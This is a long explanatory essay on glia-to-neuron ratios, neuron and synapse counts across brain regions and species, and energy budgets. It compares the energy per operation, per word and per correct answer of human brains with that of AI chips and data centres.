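For decades, major textbooks stated that the human brain has ten glia for every neuron. Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, found no experimental support for this figure. They stained cell nuclei, marked the neurons, and identified cells one by one through the full depth of the cortex. In temporal cortex from three people, they classified 13,473 cells and found 1.5 glia per neuron. They also classified 25,003 cells in the touch area of the cortex in six mice. In the four mice where they could tell glia from blood vessel cells, they found 0.4 glia per neuron.

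The ratio of glia to neurons depends on which layer and which cells researchers count. In the human samples, the outermost layer had about five glia per neuron, and the layer below it had one for every two neurons. Blood vessel cells made up 25% of all cells. Many older methods can't tell these from glia, and counting every non-neuronal cell as glia would have raised the human ratio from 1.5 to 2.3. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues list earlier studies of the human cortex, most of which found between one and two glia per neuron. The highest ratio was 2.7.

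Other methods agree reasonably well. *Conservation and divergence of cortical cell organization in human and mouse* identified cells by the genes they use and found that 63% of cells in the human temporal cortex were non-neuronal, compared with 69% in the direct count. Shapson-Coe and colleagues counted 32,315 glia and 16,087 neurons, a ratio of two to one, but their sample includes white matter, where the glia that make myelin are especially common. In the larger part of their mouse block, Bae and colleagues identified 144,120 nuclei and about 84,000 neurons, so 58% of the cells were neurons, close to the 62% that Plaza-Alonso and colleagues counted in a different part of the mouse cortex.

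Human cortex has more glia per neuron mainly because its neurons are further apart. The human sample of Shapson-Coe and colleagues had about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, and comparable mouse cortex has nearly ten times as many. The ratio of glia to neurons is only about four times higher in humans, so human cortex should also have fewer glia per cubic millimetre. The recent counts imply about 24,000 in humans and over 60,000 in mice, although they come from different cortical areas. This conflicts with the claim in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* that mammals of all sizes have about 20,000.

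Glia take up little space relative to their numbers. In the human sample, they outnumber neurons two to one, but their branches fill only 16% of the volume, compared with 74% for axons and dendrites.

### What glia do for supply and for signalling

Astrocytes carry nutrients from blood vessels to synapses through branches that reach both. They can also break glucose down into lactate and pass the lactate to axon terminals, which use it to make ATP. When nearby neurons become more active, astrocytes can adjust the blood supply by changing the width of capillaries.

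Astrocytes also take part in signalling by absorbing glutamate, but they may surround synapses less closely than older images suggested. Korogod and colleagues found astrocyte branches at 62% of the synapses on spines in chemically fixed tissue, but at only 34% in frozen tissue. The distance from the edge of the synapse to the nearest astrocyte membrane was also three times greater in frozen tissue. In a living brain, glutamate may therefore spread further before a cell absorbs it. Astrocytes covered 63% of the capillary surface in frozen tissue, compared with 94% in chemically fixed tissue.

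Oligodendrocytes, the glia that make myelin, affect when signals arrive. In the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, Werbos and Wack report delays of a few milliseconds in thick fibres to more than 15 in thin ones. About 94% of the fibres that connect sensory areas have myelin, compared with 70% of those that connect areas combining several kinds of information. Since such delays can determine whether a neuron responds, myelin contributes to the brain's computation as well as protecting the axon.

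Microglia, the brain's immune cells, are closer to pure support. But a budget that counted all glia as maintenance would include cells that clear synapses and set the timing of spikes.

### Structures that do both jobs

Glial branches and blood vessels together fill about 17% of the human sample. Housekeeping accounts for a similar share of energy, 11 to 25%, in several budgets for the cerebral cortex. The two figures measure different things, however, because neurons also do housekeeping and astrocytes also recycle transmitter.

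The boundary is no clearer inside a single axon, which carries spikes but needs upkeep even when silent. Its microtubules, the tracks for transport, often run straight through a bouton. Chklovskii and colleagues counted the part of a bouton that contained microtubules as axon and the rest as synapse. This rule was reasonable for measuring wire, but it splits one continuous structure into two categories, and the tracks in the "wire" part also supply the synapse.

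Mitochondria are also hard to divide between signalling and maintenance. They sit inside axons, dendrites and glia, so a volume budget already includes them in the shares for those structures. A single mitochondrion in a dendrite can supply ATP both to the pumps that remove sodium after a signal and to the actin filaments that maintain the shape of a nearby spine. Electron microscopy can measure the mitochondrion's volume, but still images can't show how much of its ATP went to each use.

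## Neuron counts, synapse counts and energy across regions and species

Neurons vary in how tightly they pack, how many synapses they have and how much energy they use. These differences matter when people use neuron or synapse counts to compare brains or parts of the same brain.

### Where the human brain's neurons are

Most of the human brain's neurons are outside the cerebral cortex. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) puts 69 billion of the 86 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cortex. To get these figures, researchers dissolved each region in detergent to free the cell nuclei, counted them in small samples, and used a stain to tell neurons from other cells.

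The table compares each brain region's share of mass and cells with its approximate share of energy use. The mass and cell figures come from *Distribution of neurons in adult brain*, an entry in BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements. The energy figures are based on *From fossils to mind*, with the last calculated by subtracting the other two from the total.

| Region | Mass | Neurons | Other cells | Energy |
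|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 82% | 19% | 72% | nearly 60% |
| Cerebellum | 10% | 80% | 19% | 10% |
| Rest of the brain | 8% | 0.8% | 9% | 30% |

The cortex's share of mass includes the white matter beneath it, which may account for much of the last energy figure.

The often-cited total of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that it is the average of only four male brains, and calculates that the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. The women's brains were lighter, but Goriely found no clear explanation for the gap. Counts for the cortex vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

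### Neurons that regulate the body

The brainstem and hypothalamus handle much of the body's regulation. Both belong to the "rest of the brain", which holds 0.8% of the neurons, or about 0.7 billion. The two together hold fewer than that, because the category also includes the thalamus and basal ganglia, which help with perception and movement. Excluding all 0.7 billion would reduce the human total from 86 billion to just over 85 billion, a change about a twentieth of Goriely's margin of error.

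The cortex also helps regulate the body. If a tenth of cortical neurons did nothing else, they would add 1.6 billion, and the neurons devoted to the body would still make up less than 3% of the total. The real fraction of cortical neurons is unknown and may not be well defined, since one neuron can contribute both to regulating the body and to making a decision. The fraction would matter more in a comparison between an AI system and the cortex alone.

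The share of energy could be much larger than the share of neurons. If white matter used half of the 30% in the table's last row, the other half would support 0.7 billion neurons, each using nearly six times as much energy as a cortical neuron. So even if most of these neurons regulated the body and used a noticeable part of the brain's energy, excluding them would barely change the neuron count.

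### A fixed energy budget per neuron

Larger brains use less energy per gram than smaller ones. The usual explanation was that they have fewer, larger neurons per gram, each of which uses more energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, tested this with published measurements of glucose use in awake, resting animals. She multiplied glucose use per gram by brain mass and divided by the number of neurons. The result is the average energy needed to support one neuron, including the energy used by glia.

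| Species | Brain mass (grams) | Neurons | Glucose per gram (µmol/min) | Glucose per neuron (10⁻⁹ µmol/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.42 | 71 million | 0.89 | 5.2 |
| Rat | 1.8 | 200 million | 0.68 | 6.1 |
| Squirrel | 5.5 | 472 million | 0.60 | 7.1 |
| Macaque | 87 | 6.4 billion | 0.36 | 4.9 |
| Baboon | 149 | 10.9 billion | 0.44 | 6.0 |
| Human | 1,509 | 86 billion | 0.31 | 5.4 |

The number of neurons varies 1,213-fold across these species, but glucose use per neuron varies only 1.4-fold and has no significant relationship with brain size or neuron density.

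The constant applies to whole brains or to the same region in different species. Within each species, a cortical neuron uses at least ten times as much glucose as a cerebellar one. The averages are 15 and 0.87 in the table's units, a ratio of about 17. This fits the ion-based budgets, in which the cerebellum's many granule cells each use little energy.

If the energy budget per neuron is fixed, the human brain uses a large share of the body's energy because it has many neurons. Humans have many neurons because primate brains pack them efficiently. By the scaling rules in Herculano-Houzel's 2009 paper, a tenfold increase in neurons makes a primate brain about 11 times as heavy and a rodent brain 35 times as heavy. A rodent brain of human size would have only 12 billion neurons.

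On average, a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day. Herculano-Houzel estimates that an orangutan's 30 billion neurons use 180 kilocalories a day, about a tenth of what a female eats when fruit is scarce. Doubling the neurons would require another 180 kilocalories a day. She suggests that cooking, which makes food quicker to eat and richer in usable energy, helped human ancestors get enough energy for more neurons.

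If neurons had a fixed energy budget, larger ones would have to fire less often or have weaker synapses, because they have more membrane to keep charged and often more synapses. Based on Lennie's estimate of the ATP used per spike, a human cortical neuron with the same budget as a rodent one could fire only about a third as often. Yu and colleagues' estimate of a quarter is similar, but it is based partly on measurements of metabolism, so it is not an independent check.

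### How well the claim holds up

With only six species, a moderate trend could easily be missed, because a rank correlation would have to reach almost 0.9 to be statistically significant. The nearly perfect fit between total glucose use and neuron number depends largely on the human data, because human totals are much larger than the others. Herculano-Houzel also treats the match between predicted and measured glucose use as validation, although she based the predictions on the average of the same six species.

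Glucose use per neuron is less constant for individual regions than for whole brains. Its standard deviation is 13% of the mean for the whole brain, but about a third for the cortex and two fifths for the cerebellum. In the power law she fitted to the cerebellum, glucose use rises as the number of neurons to the power 0.88. At that rate, a cerebellum with a thousand times as many neurons would use less than half as much glucose per neuron.

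Oxygen use per neuron, measured in four of the six species, varies 1.8-fold. The macaque has the lowest glucose use per neuron of the six but the highest oxygen use of the four. Burning one glucose molecule completely takes six oxygen molecules, but the ratio is 7.4 in the macaque data and only 3.5 in the baboon data. The glucose and oxygen measurements evidently come from studies that don't match well. Measurement error alone could therefore produce much of the variation between species, or hide a real difference.

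Uncertainty about the number of human neurons matters less. If the women's brains, with 67 billion neurons, used glucose at the same rate per gram, each neuron would use about 5.9 in the table's units, well within the range of the other species. The cortex is a bigger problem. Lennie's figures imply that the human cortex uses 190 micromoles of glucose a minute, or about 19 units per neuron if it has 10.2 billion neurons and 9 if it has 21 billion.

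*From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism* (Herculano-Houzel and Rothman, 2022) reports that, among mammals, suitable whole-brain measurements still exist for only the same six species. Measuring an elephant's brain would be a particularly good test of the whole-brain average. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, with 251 billion of them in the cerebellum. Based on the whole-brain average, this brain would use about 1,490 micromoles of glucose a minute. Using the separate averages for cerebellar and cortical neurons, and treating the other 6 billion neurons as cortical, gives only about 310, plus whatever the white matter uses. The whole-brain average may work in the six species only because the cerebellum holds a similar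 share of the neurons in each.

Birds do not follow the rule. von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022), in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, scanned awake and anaesthetised pigeons with PET. Neurons in the awake pigeons used an average of about 1.9 each in the table's units, a third of the mammalian average. According to Scientific American, the researchers measured glucose use per gram but took the number of neurons per gram from a 2016 study, so any mismatch between the two groups of birds would affect the result. Bird neurons are small, but Onur Güntürkün, who led the research team, says in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022) that size alone cannot explain the difference. He suggests that birds' higher body temperature may contribute, along with factors not yet identified.

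A fixed budget therefore looks like a reasonable approximation for rodent and primate brains, but there is little evidence that it holds for neurons in general.

### Supply or demand

Researchers also disagree about what sets a neuron's energy use. The ion-based budgets assume that activity determines how much energy a neuron needs and that the blood supplies it. Herculano-Houzel and Rothman argue that supply limits energy use. In both mice and humans, the resting brain takes up about 40% of the oxygen in its blood. When a region becomes more active, its blood flow can roughly double, but oxygen must still diffuse out through the walls of a fixed number of capillaries. In their model, this limits the increase in oxygen use to about 40%.

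In *Energy supply per neuron is constrained by capillary density*, Ventura-Antunes and Herculano-Houzel (2022) examined ten structures in the brains of five mice. Neuron density varied at least 100-fold, while capillaries typically filled 0.7 to 1.5% of the tissue, so each neuron has a smaller share of the blood supply where neurons are crowded. They concluded that large neurons use more energy because more is available to them.

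The same anatomy also fits the older view. Densely packed neurons are small, and granule cells have few inputs, so a cubic millimetre of small neurons may need no more blood than the same volume of large ones. The mouse study counted cells and capillaries but didn't measure energy use, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. Under either explanation, energy per neuron varies widely within a single brain.

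### Energy pathways and energy-saving neurons

Regions of the human cortex also differ in how they process glucose. *Five energy metabolism pathways show distinct regional distributions and lifespan trajectories* (Pourmajidian, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) used gene activity in donated brains to map five pathways across 400 cortical regions. Genes for glycolysis and for the final, oxygen-using stage of ATP production were most active in similar regions, including the motor and prefrontal cortex. Genes for the pentose phosphate pathway, which turns glucose into building materials for the cell, were instead most active in the visual cortex. Some of the glucose that a scan detects may therefore go directly into upkeep instead of being used to make ATP.

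Gene activity is an indirect guide to energy use. The genes for ATP production were relatively inactive in the visual cortex, although scans show that it uses a lot of glucose and oxygen. Pourmajidian and colleagues suggest that averaging over the whole visual cortex hides differences between its parts, and they found that these genes were more active in the areas that process motion and location than in those that identify objects. The gene-activity maps also omit the genes in mitochondria's own DNA. The maps can show that regions differ in their chemistry, but not how much ATP each region uses.

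Neurons of the same type can differ between species. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (Szegedi, Douida and colleagues, 2026) reviews a class of inhibitory neurons that fire rapidly and use a lot of energy. These cells have a higher electrical resistance in humans than in rodents, so fewer ions leak through the membrane. In Attwell and Laughlin's formula, doubling the resistance halves the ATP needed to maintain the resting potential. The human cells also rest closer to the threshold for a spike, which offsets part of the saving. A shift from −70 to −65 millivolts would raise ATP use by about 10% at the same resistance.

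Other features probably save energy too. In humans, 60 to 80% of these neurons have some myelin on their axons, compared with 25 to 40% in mice, and their dendrites have fewer branches. The review infers the savings from the cells' electrical properties and anatomy, not from direct measurements of ATP use.

Some excitatory neurons may save energy in a similar way. Werbos and Wack describe a comparison of large neurons in the fifth layer of the cortex in ten mammals, from shrews to humans. In nine species, larger neurons had more ion channels per unit of membrane. Human neurons had far fewer of two kinds of channel than this pattern predicts. Werbos and Wack propose that the saved energy went into long-range connections, but the channel counts don't show where any saved energy went.

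### Fewer synapses per neuron in macaques

In *Primate neuronal connections are sparse in cortex as compared to mouse*, Wildenberg and colleagues (2021) report that neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, have fewer synapses in macaques than in mice. This contradicts the common assumption that cleverer animals have more connections per neuron. The team used electron microscopy to compare similar neurons in the upper layers of this region in adult animals. According to the University of Chicago's *UChicago, Argonne study finds mouse neurons have two to five times more synapses*, they measured a total of nearly 6,000 synapses across 107 macaque neurons and over 9,700 across 81 mouse neurons.

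These totals come to about 56 synapses per macaque neuron and 120 per mouse neuron. Cortical neurons normally have thousands, so the samples must include only part of each cell, and these ratios are not the true numbers per neuron. Wildenberg and colleagues compared matching types of neuron and concluded that mouse neurons receive two to five times as many excitatory and inhibitory synapses as macaque neurons. The difference was greater for excitatory synapses. An earlier version of the paper, *Primate neuronal connections are sparse as compared to mouse* (Wildenberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2020), found that cell bodies had similar volumes in both species and dendrites branched similarly, so smaller neurons in macaques are not an obvious explanation.

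To test whether energy could explain the difference, the team trained artificial recurrent networks, in which units feed signals back to one another, on several cognitive tasks. They penalised some networks for the activity of their units, to represent the energy used by spikes, and others for creating and maintaining connections. Training had to balance performance against the penalty, so a connection survived only if it helped enough with the task. As networks grew, the penalty on connections reduced the number of connections per unit, as in the macaque, but the penalty on activity did not.

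The model shows that an energy limit could produce the trend, but not that it did so in evolution. Part of the result may be arithmetic, since if a task needs a fixed total of useful connections, doubling the number of units halves the connections per unit. The model also separates two uses of energy that are linked in a real brain, where a spike uses more ATP if it reaches more synapses. Karbowski's figures suggest that maintaining a synapse takes far less energy than using it. The penalty on connections may therefore represent the energy of transmission better than that of maintenance.

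The finding doesn't apply to the whole cortex. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* reports that mouse neurons have more dendritic spines than those in the macaque's visual cortex, but fewer than those in its dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area important for working memory. According to *Pyramidal cells in V1 of African rodents are bigger, more branched*, neurons in the primary visual cortex have more spines in larger-brained rodents but roughly the same number in primates of all sizes. In part of the primate prefrontal cortex, though, the number rises with the size of the region.

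Species also differ in which types of neuron their synapses connect. *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex* found 2.5 times as many inhibitory neurons in human samples as in mouse samples, but no matching increase in the inhibition that excitatory neurons receive. Many of the additional connections run from one inhibitory neuron to another.

Neurons and synapses vary, even among mammals. Macaques and mice use nearly the same amount of glucose per neuron across the whole brain. If that were also true in the visual cortex, each macaque synapse there would have two to five times as much energy available as a mouse synapse.

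## Energy per operation in brains and AI hardware

People often compare the human brain's power use, about 20 watts, with that of a large computer. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026), for example, puts it at less than a millionth of what the world's largest supercomputer uses. Watts measure only how fast a system uses energy. To compare efficiency, we also need to know how much work each system does and which supporting functions each total includes.

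### A brain and a data centre

A data centre serves many people at once. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours. That is 864 joules, which a 20-watt brain uses in 43 seconds. A data centre drawing 20 megawatts, a million times as much as the brain, could answer about 23,000 such prompts every second.

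Sharing a chip also reduces the energy each user needs. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If it works on a batch of requests together, it can read the weights once for all of them. *More than MACs* describes the effect with a simple formula:

energy per token = (m × b + k) ÷ b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy needed to load the weights, and m is the energy each request adds.

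A rough calculation shows how large k can be. A model with 32 billion weights of two bytes each fills 64 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip reads its main memory at up to 3.3 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes about 19 milliseconds. If the chip draws 500 watts, the pass uses about 10 joules, and with only one user it produces one token. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 0.15 joules per token for a model of this size on the newer B200 chip, with batches of up to 512 conversations.

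A brain can't share its work in this way, but it doesn't have to move its weights, because each synapse both stores and applies its own weight. *More than MACs* estimates that a human brain stores 59 to 590 terabytes, at 4.7 bits per synapse. The largest memory among the 170 AI chips the paper surveyed was 0.288 terabytes.

Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt excludes the energy used to train the model. *More than MACs* reports that training a large model can take billions of watt-hours. One billion would supply a person's whole body, at 100 watts, for about 1,140 years. The paper equates 25 years of human life, or about 22 million watt-hours, with training a fairly small model of 10 billion parameters. Every person has to learn separately, but a company can copy a trained model with almost no additional energy. Divided among ten billion prompts, a billion watt-hours of training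 adds 0.1 watt-hours to each.

### Operations per joule

*More than MACs* also compares the energy of single operations. It counts each spike that arrives at a synapse as one operation, roughly equivalent to multiplying an input by a weight in an artificial network. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, an average of 0.7 spikes a second and 20 watts, the calculation is:

operations per joule = synapses × spikes per second ÷ watts

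low estimate: 10¹⁴ × 0.7 ÷ 20 = 3.5 × 10¹²

high estimate: 10¹⁵ × 0.7 ÷ 20 = 3.5 × 10¹³

The brain therefore performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, and each takes between 0.03 and 0.3 trillionths of a joule.

This calculation attributes all of the brain's energy use to its synapses, including the energy used for maintenance. The table shows the results if we exclude maintenance, assuming it takes 25% or 50% of the total. The last row instead adds the energy used by the rest of the body.

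| Energy counted | Watts | Trillion operations per joule, 10¹⁴ synapses | Trillion operations per joule, 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 20 | 3.5 | 35 |
| Signalling only, if maintenance takes 25% | 15 | 4.7 | 47 |
| Signalling only, if maintenance takes 50% | 10 | 7 | 70 |
| Whole body | 100 | 0.7 | 7 |

Leaving out maintenance raises the result by a third or doubles it, while the uncertainty about the number of synapses changes it tenfold. Using Lennie's firing rate of 0.16 spikes a second would divide the result by more than four. If a quarter of spikes release transmitter, counting only those would divide it by four.

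The correction also makes the brain look more efficient. Maintenance doesn't change the number of spikes that reach synapses, so if it takes a larger share of the brain's energy, the brain performs the same operations with less signalling energy. If maintenance takes most of the energy, signalling is even more efficient than the usual figures suggest.

Most of the 170 chips in the survey perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule. Some chips that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed that figure. *More than MACs* predicts that a digital multiplication could take no more energy than a synaptic operation within about a decade.

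Chips perform fewer operations in practice than their ratings suggest. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) reports that clusters of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) reach only 45 to 55% of their theoretical speed. The energy measurements of Chung and colleagues imply a larger shortfall for language models. If a model uses each of its 32 billion weights once per token, and a token takes 0.15 joules, the chip performs about 0.2 trillion weight operations per joule. That is roughly 17 times fewer than the low estimate for the brain. (Chip makers usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, which would halve the gap.)

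More operations per joule doesn't always mean less energy for the same job. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Chung and colleagues compared the 32-billion-weight model with a mixture-of-experts model of similar size that uses about 3 billion weights at a time. On reasoning problems, the second model used 3.56 times less energy per token because it needed far fewer weight operations, even though it performed only about a third as many of them per joule.

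A synaptic event also probably isn't the same amount of work as a multiplication, since a synapse's response varies with chance and recent activity. Chiel and colleagues suggest that researchers may not know the brain's efficiency in a chip's units until they define a biological equivalent of a chip's operation.

### Energy per word and per answer

Comparing energy per word avoids having to define an operation. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 20 × 60 ÷ 200 = 6 joules per word. The figure is 12 joules at 100 words a minute and 4 joules at 300. *More than MACs* assumes two tokens per word and finds that language models on H100 and B200 chips use distinctly less energy per word than the brain.

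Measurements by Chung and colleagues agree, since 0.15 to 0.31 joules per token is 0.3 to 0.6 joules per word. But the result depends on how the operator runs the model. *Photons = Tokens* gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token, or 0.7 to 14 joules per word, which includes the human figure. A model serving a single user at 10 joules per token would use 20 joules per word, more than three times as much as a speaker's brain.

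The brain's 6 joules per word also power seeing, hearing and running the body. *More than MACs* includes the energy for these functions because a speaker can't switch them off. If cellular maintenance uses 25% or 50% of the total, subtracting it leaves 4.5 or 3 joules per word, still well above the figures for efficiently shared chips.

Joules per word can also be misleading when a model reasons at length before answering. Chung and colleagues found that the same 32-billion-weight model used 95 joules per response in ordinary conversation but 2,192 on graduate-level science questions, where it generated about 11 times as many tokens. If 200 words of such a response were useful, the model would use 11 joules per useful word. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) adds that a longer response can raise the total energy while lowering the energy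 per token, because it spreads fixed energy use over more tokens. The 6-joule figure for people also excludes the energy they use thinking before they speak.

Competition problems allow a fairer comparison because they have right answers and both people and models attempt them. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested models on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Among the models that scored above 80%, each correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours of GPU energy. Human contestants have three hours to solve 15 problems, and a 20-watt brain uses 60 watt-hours in that time. That is 4 watt-hours per correct answer for a perfect score and 12 for a contestant who solves five. Both figures fall within the models' range, so neither brains nor models are clearly more energy-efficient on this task.

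Using more energy doesn't always produce a better answer. Yang and Armour compared 44 pairs in which the same model ran with and without its reasoning mode. Reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and usually raised the score, but eight of the models did worse, partly because some reached a length limit before finishing their answers.

### Support costs in machines

AI hardware also uses energy on things other than arithmetic. Elsworth and colleagues counted the energy used by the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory that accompany them, idle machines, and the data centre's cooling and power supply. From Google's figures, Yang and Armour report that the total is about 1.7 times what the active AI chips use, so the chips account for roughly 59% of it. Idle machines use 10%, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Google's facilities use about 1.1 times as much energy as the computers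 inside them, so cooling and power supply account for about 9%. The accompanying processors and memory use the remaining 22% or so.

These shares resemble some estimates for maintenance in brains, but the categories don't match. The 59% includes much work besides arithmetic, mainly moving data. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) separates a language model's energy use into arithmetic, reading the weights, and writing and rereading a cache of intermediate results from earlier tokens. This cache grows as the text gets longer. In the long responses that Yang and Armour tested, tokens near the end took 2 to 4.9 times as much energy as those near the beginning, partly because large caches left room for fewer requests at once. Moving data is more like the brain's communication than its maintenance, because it carries information to where the chip uses it.

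Refreshing memory is a closer match for maintenance. The main memory of an AI chip stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the hardware has to rewrite it many times a second, even when the data is not in use. This resembles the pumping that maintains a neuron's resting potential. Memory also needs error correction, because stray charges and faults can flip bits. A common scheme adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. Published measurements usually include refresh and error correction in the total energy for the chip or its memory, so it is unclear how much each uses.

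Chips also draw static power whether or not they are computing. In an example from Chung and colleagues, a chip that uses only 60% of its computing units still draws static power for all of them. Google's idle machines, like full synaptic vesicles, do no work while they wait but let the system respond at once when demand rises. Both therefore raise the question of whether the energy spent on them counts as signalling or maintenance.

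The data centre's energy total includes cooling, but the brain's 20 watts include only part of the energy needed to cool it. Blood carries away the brain's heat, and the 20 watts exclude the energy used by the heart to pump that blood, by the lungs to supply oxygen and by the gut to supply glucose. Counting the whole body multiplies the brain's energy use by five, a larger overhead than Google's factor of 1.7.

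Figures for energy per token favour chips by leaving out the energy used to make them. A brain builds and repairs itself, and its 20 watts includes the energy for repairs. A chip can't rebuild its worn parts and must eventually be replaced. Elsworth and colleagues count the manufacture of AI chips in their estimate of carbon emissions but not in their energy figure of 0.24 watt-hours. Prices suggest that the omission could matter. The chips in the workstation-scale systems that Yang and Armour compared at equal speed cost $24,000 to $34,000 second-hand, whereas a year's electricity for those systems cost $500 to $1,700. Price is a poor measure of manufacturing energy, though, because it also reflects research, scarcity and profit.

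The equipment that supports living neurons can also use far more power than the neurons themselves. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) connected dishes of human neurons to computers and trained them to steer through a simulated grid. The equipment that kept one dish alive and exchanged signals with it drew a median of 22.7 watts, slightly more than a whole human brain uses. Some dishes started with 200,000 neurons, which would need about 50 millionths of a watt at the average rate for neurons in a human brain, so almost all of the power went to the equipment. Zhou and colleagues don't convert the result into operations per watt, because nobody yet knows how to measure what such a dish of neurons computes.

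### How close brains come to physical limits

If brains were near the physical limit of efficiency, engineers could not build machines that do the same work with much less energy. Jacob Cannell argues that advanced AI will have to be brain-like, and he bases his case on two estimates of the minimum energy a brain needs.

The first estimate is for wiring. Cannell assumes that sending one bit along one nanometre of wire takes at least 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A brain has about 10¹⁸ nanometres of axons and dendrites, and he assumes an average rate of 10 bits a second, which gives 1 watt. The second estimate is for synapses. He treats each synaptic event as a multiplication with 8-bit precision, which a device could perform with about 100,000 charged particles and 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ events a second, that is 0.1 to 1 watt. Since he puts the brain's usable power at about 10 watts, he concludes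 that it operates within roughly a factor of ten of the limit.

Critics dispute Cannell's estimate of the minimum energy needed to send a bit along a wire, because ordinary cables seem to use less. One pointed out that a 100-metre copper network cable can carry 10 billion bits a second in each direction with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 20 to 50 times less energy per bit per nanometre than Cannell's minimum. Such a cable is vastly thicker than an axon, so a brain may not be able to match it, but the example shows that the minimum doesn't apply to all wires.

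The synapse estimate depends heavily on precision. In Cannell's formula, each extra bit multiplies the number of charged particles by four. Using 5 bits, close to the 4.7 bits in *More than MACs*, instead of 8 would cut the minimum energy by a factor of 64. Cannell replies that synapses vary, and that the most precise ones account for most of the energy. Critics also doubt that all of this activity is useful. Engineers can often remove many of an artificial network's connections without changing what it does. If the same is true of brains, their circuits could waste energy even if each synapse is efficient.

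Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, showed that estimates of the brain's energy efficiency depend heavily on what counts as an operation. He divided the brain's 20 watts by Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit, and got 1.6 × 10²² erasures a second. His value for the limit at body temperature was less than half the correct one, so the result should be about 7 × 10²¹, or about 8 million a second for each of 8 × 10¹⁴ synapses. A detailed simulation of a synapse's electrical behaviour takes about 1.2 million arithmetic operations a second. If each of these operations erases one bit, the brain uses only about seven times the energy Landauer's limit requires.

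Sandberg then made the same comparison using the information a network of neurons loses as it runs. In one mathematical model, the network loses about one bit per spike. With 100 billion neurons each firing once a second, erasing that much information would take at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, about 70 billion times less than the brain uses. The two calculations differ by a factor of ten billion because the first counts every step of a simulation and the second counts only lost information.

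The same difference explains much of the gap between Cannell's factor of ten and the factor of 10⁸ that Levy and Calvert found for neural computation. Cannell asks how much energy a device would need to reproduce every synaptic event at a given precision, whereas Levy and Calvert ask how much energy a neuron uses per bit of information it produces. Both estimates could be roughly right, but only an answer to Cannell's question limits machines that copy the brain's methods, and neither answer limits machines that solve the same problems differently.

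Sandberg made this point in reply to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had argued that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. At the average efficiency of computers then in use, 10 terawatts would support 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, more than most estimates of what a brain performs. Sandberg also questioned whether a machine needs to reproduce those operations. A computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person might take an hour, because the person uses a much slower and more redundant process.

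Recent AI systems are evidence for Sandberg's view. Chips can use less energy than the brain per word of text, even when they perform far fewer weight operations per joule than the brain's estimated synaptic operations per joule. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in one year. Better software contributed to that fall, so energy per answer can drop substantially without any change in a chip's physical limits.

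## What the budgets imply for comparing neuron and synapse counts with artificial networks

Comparisons between the size of a brain and the size of an AI model usually rest on an argument with three premises:

1. A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. One synapse does about as much for a brain as one parameter does for an artificial network.
3. What a system can do depends mainly on how many of these connections it has.

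If all three hold, an artificial network needs about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ parameters to match a person. *Physical Foundation Models* and Hinton's remark about GPT-4 both start from counts like this. But *Physical Foundation Models* questions whether one synapse is equivalent to only one parameter, and Hinton doubts that size matters most.

Some comparisons match a language model with only the cortex's language areas. Suppose these areas hold 6% of the cortex's 16 billion neurons. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reports that most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron. The language areas would then have roughly 1 to 10 trillion synapses, and a model with a trillion parameters would already be at or near human size. Leaving out the rest of the brain lowers the target by a factor of 10 to 1,000, depending on the synapse counts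 used.

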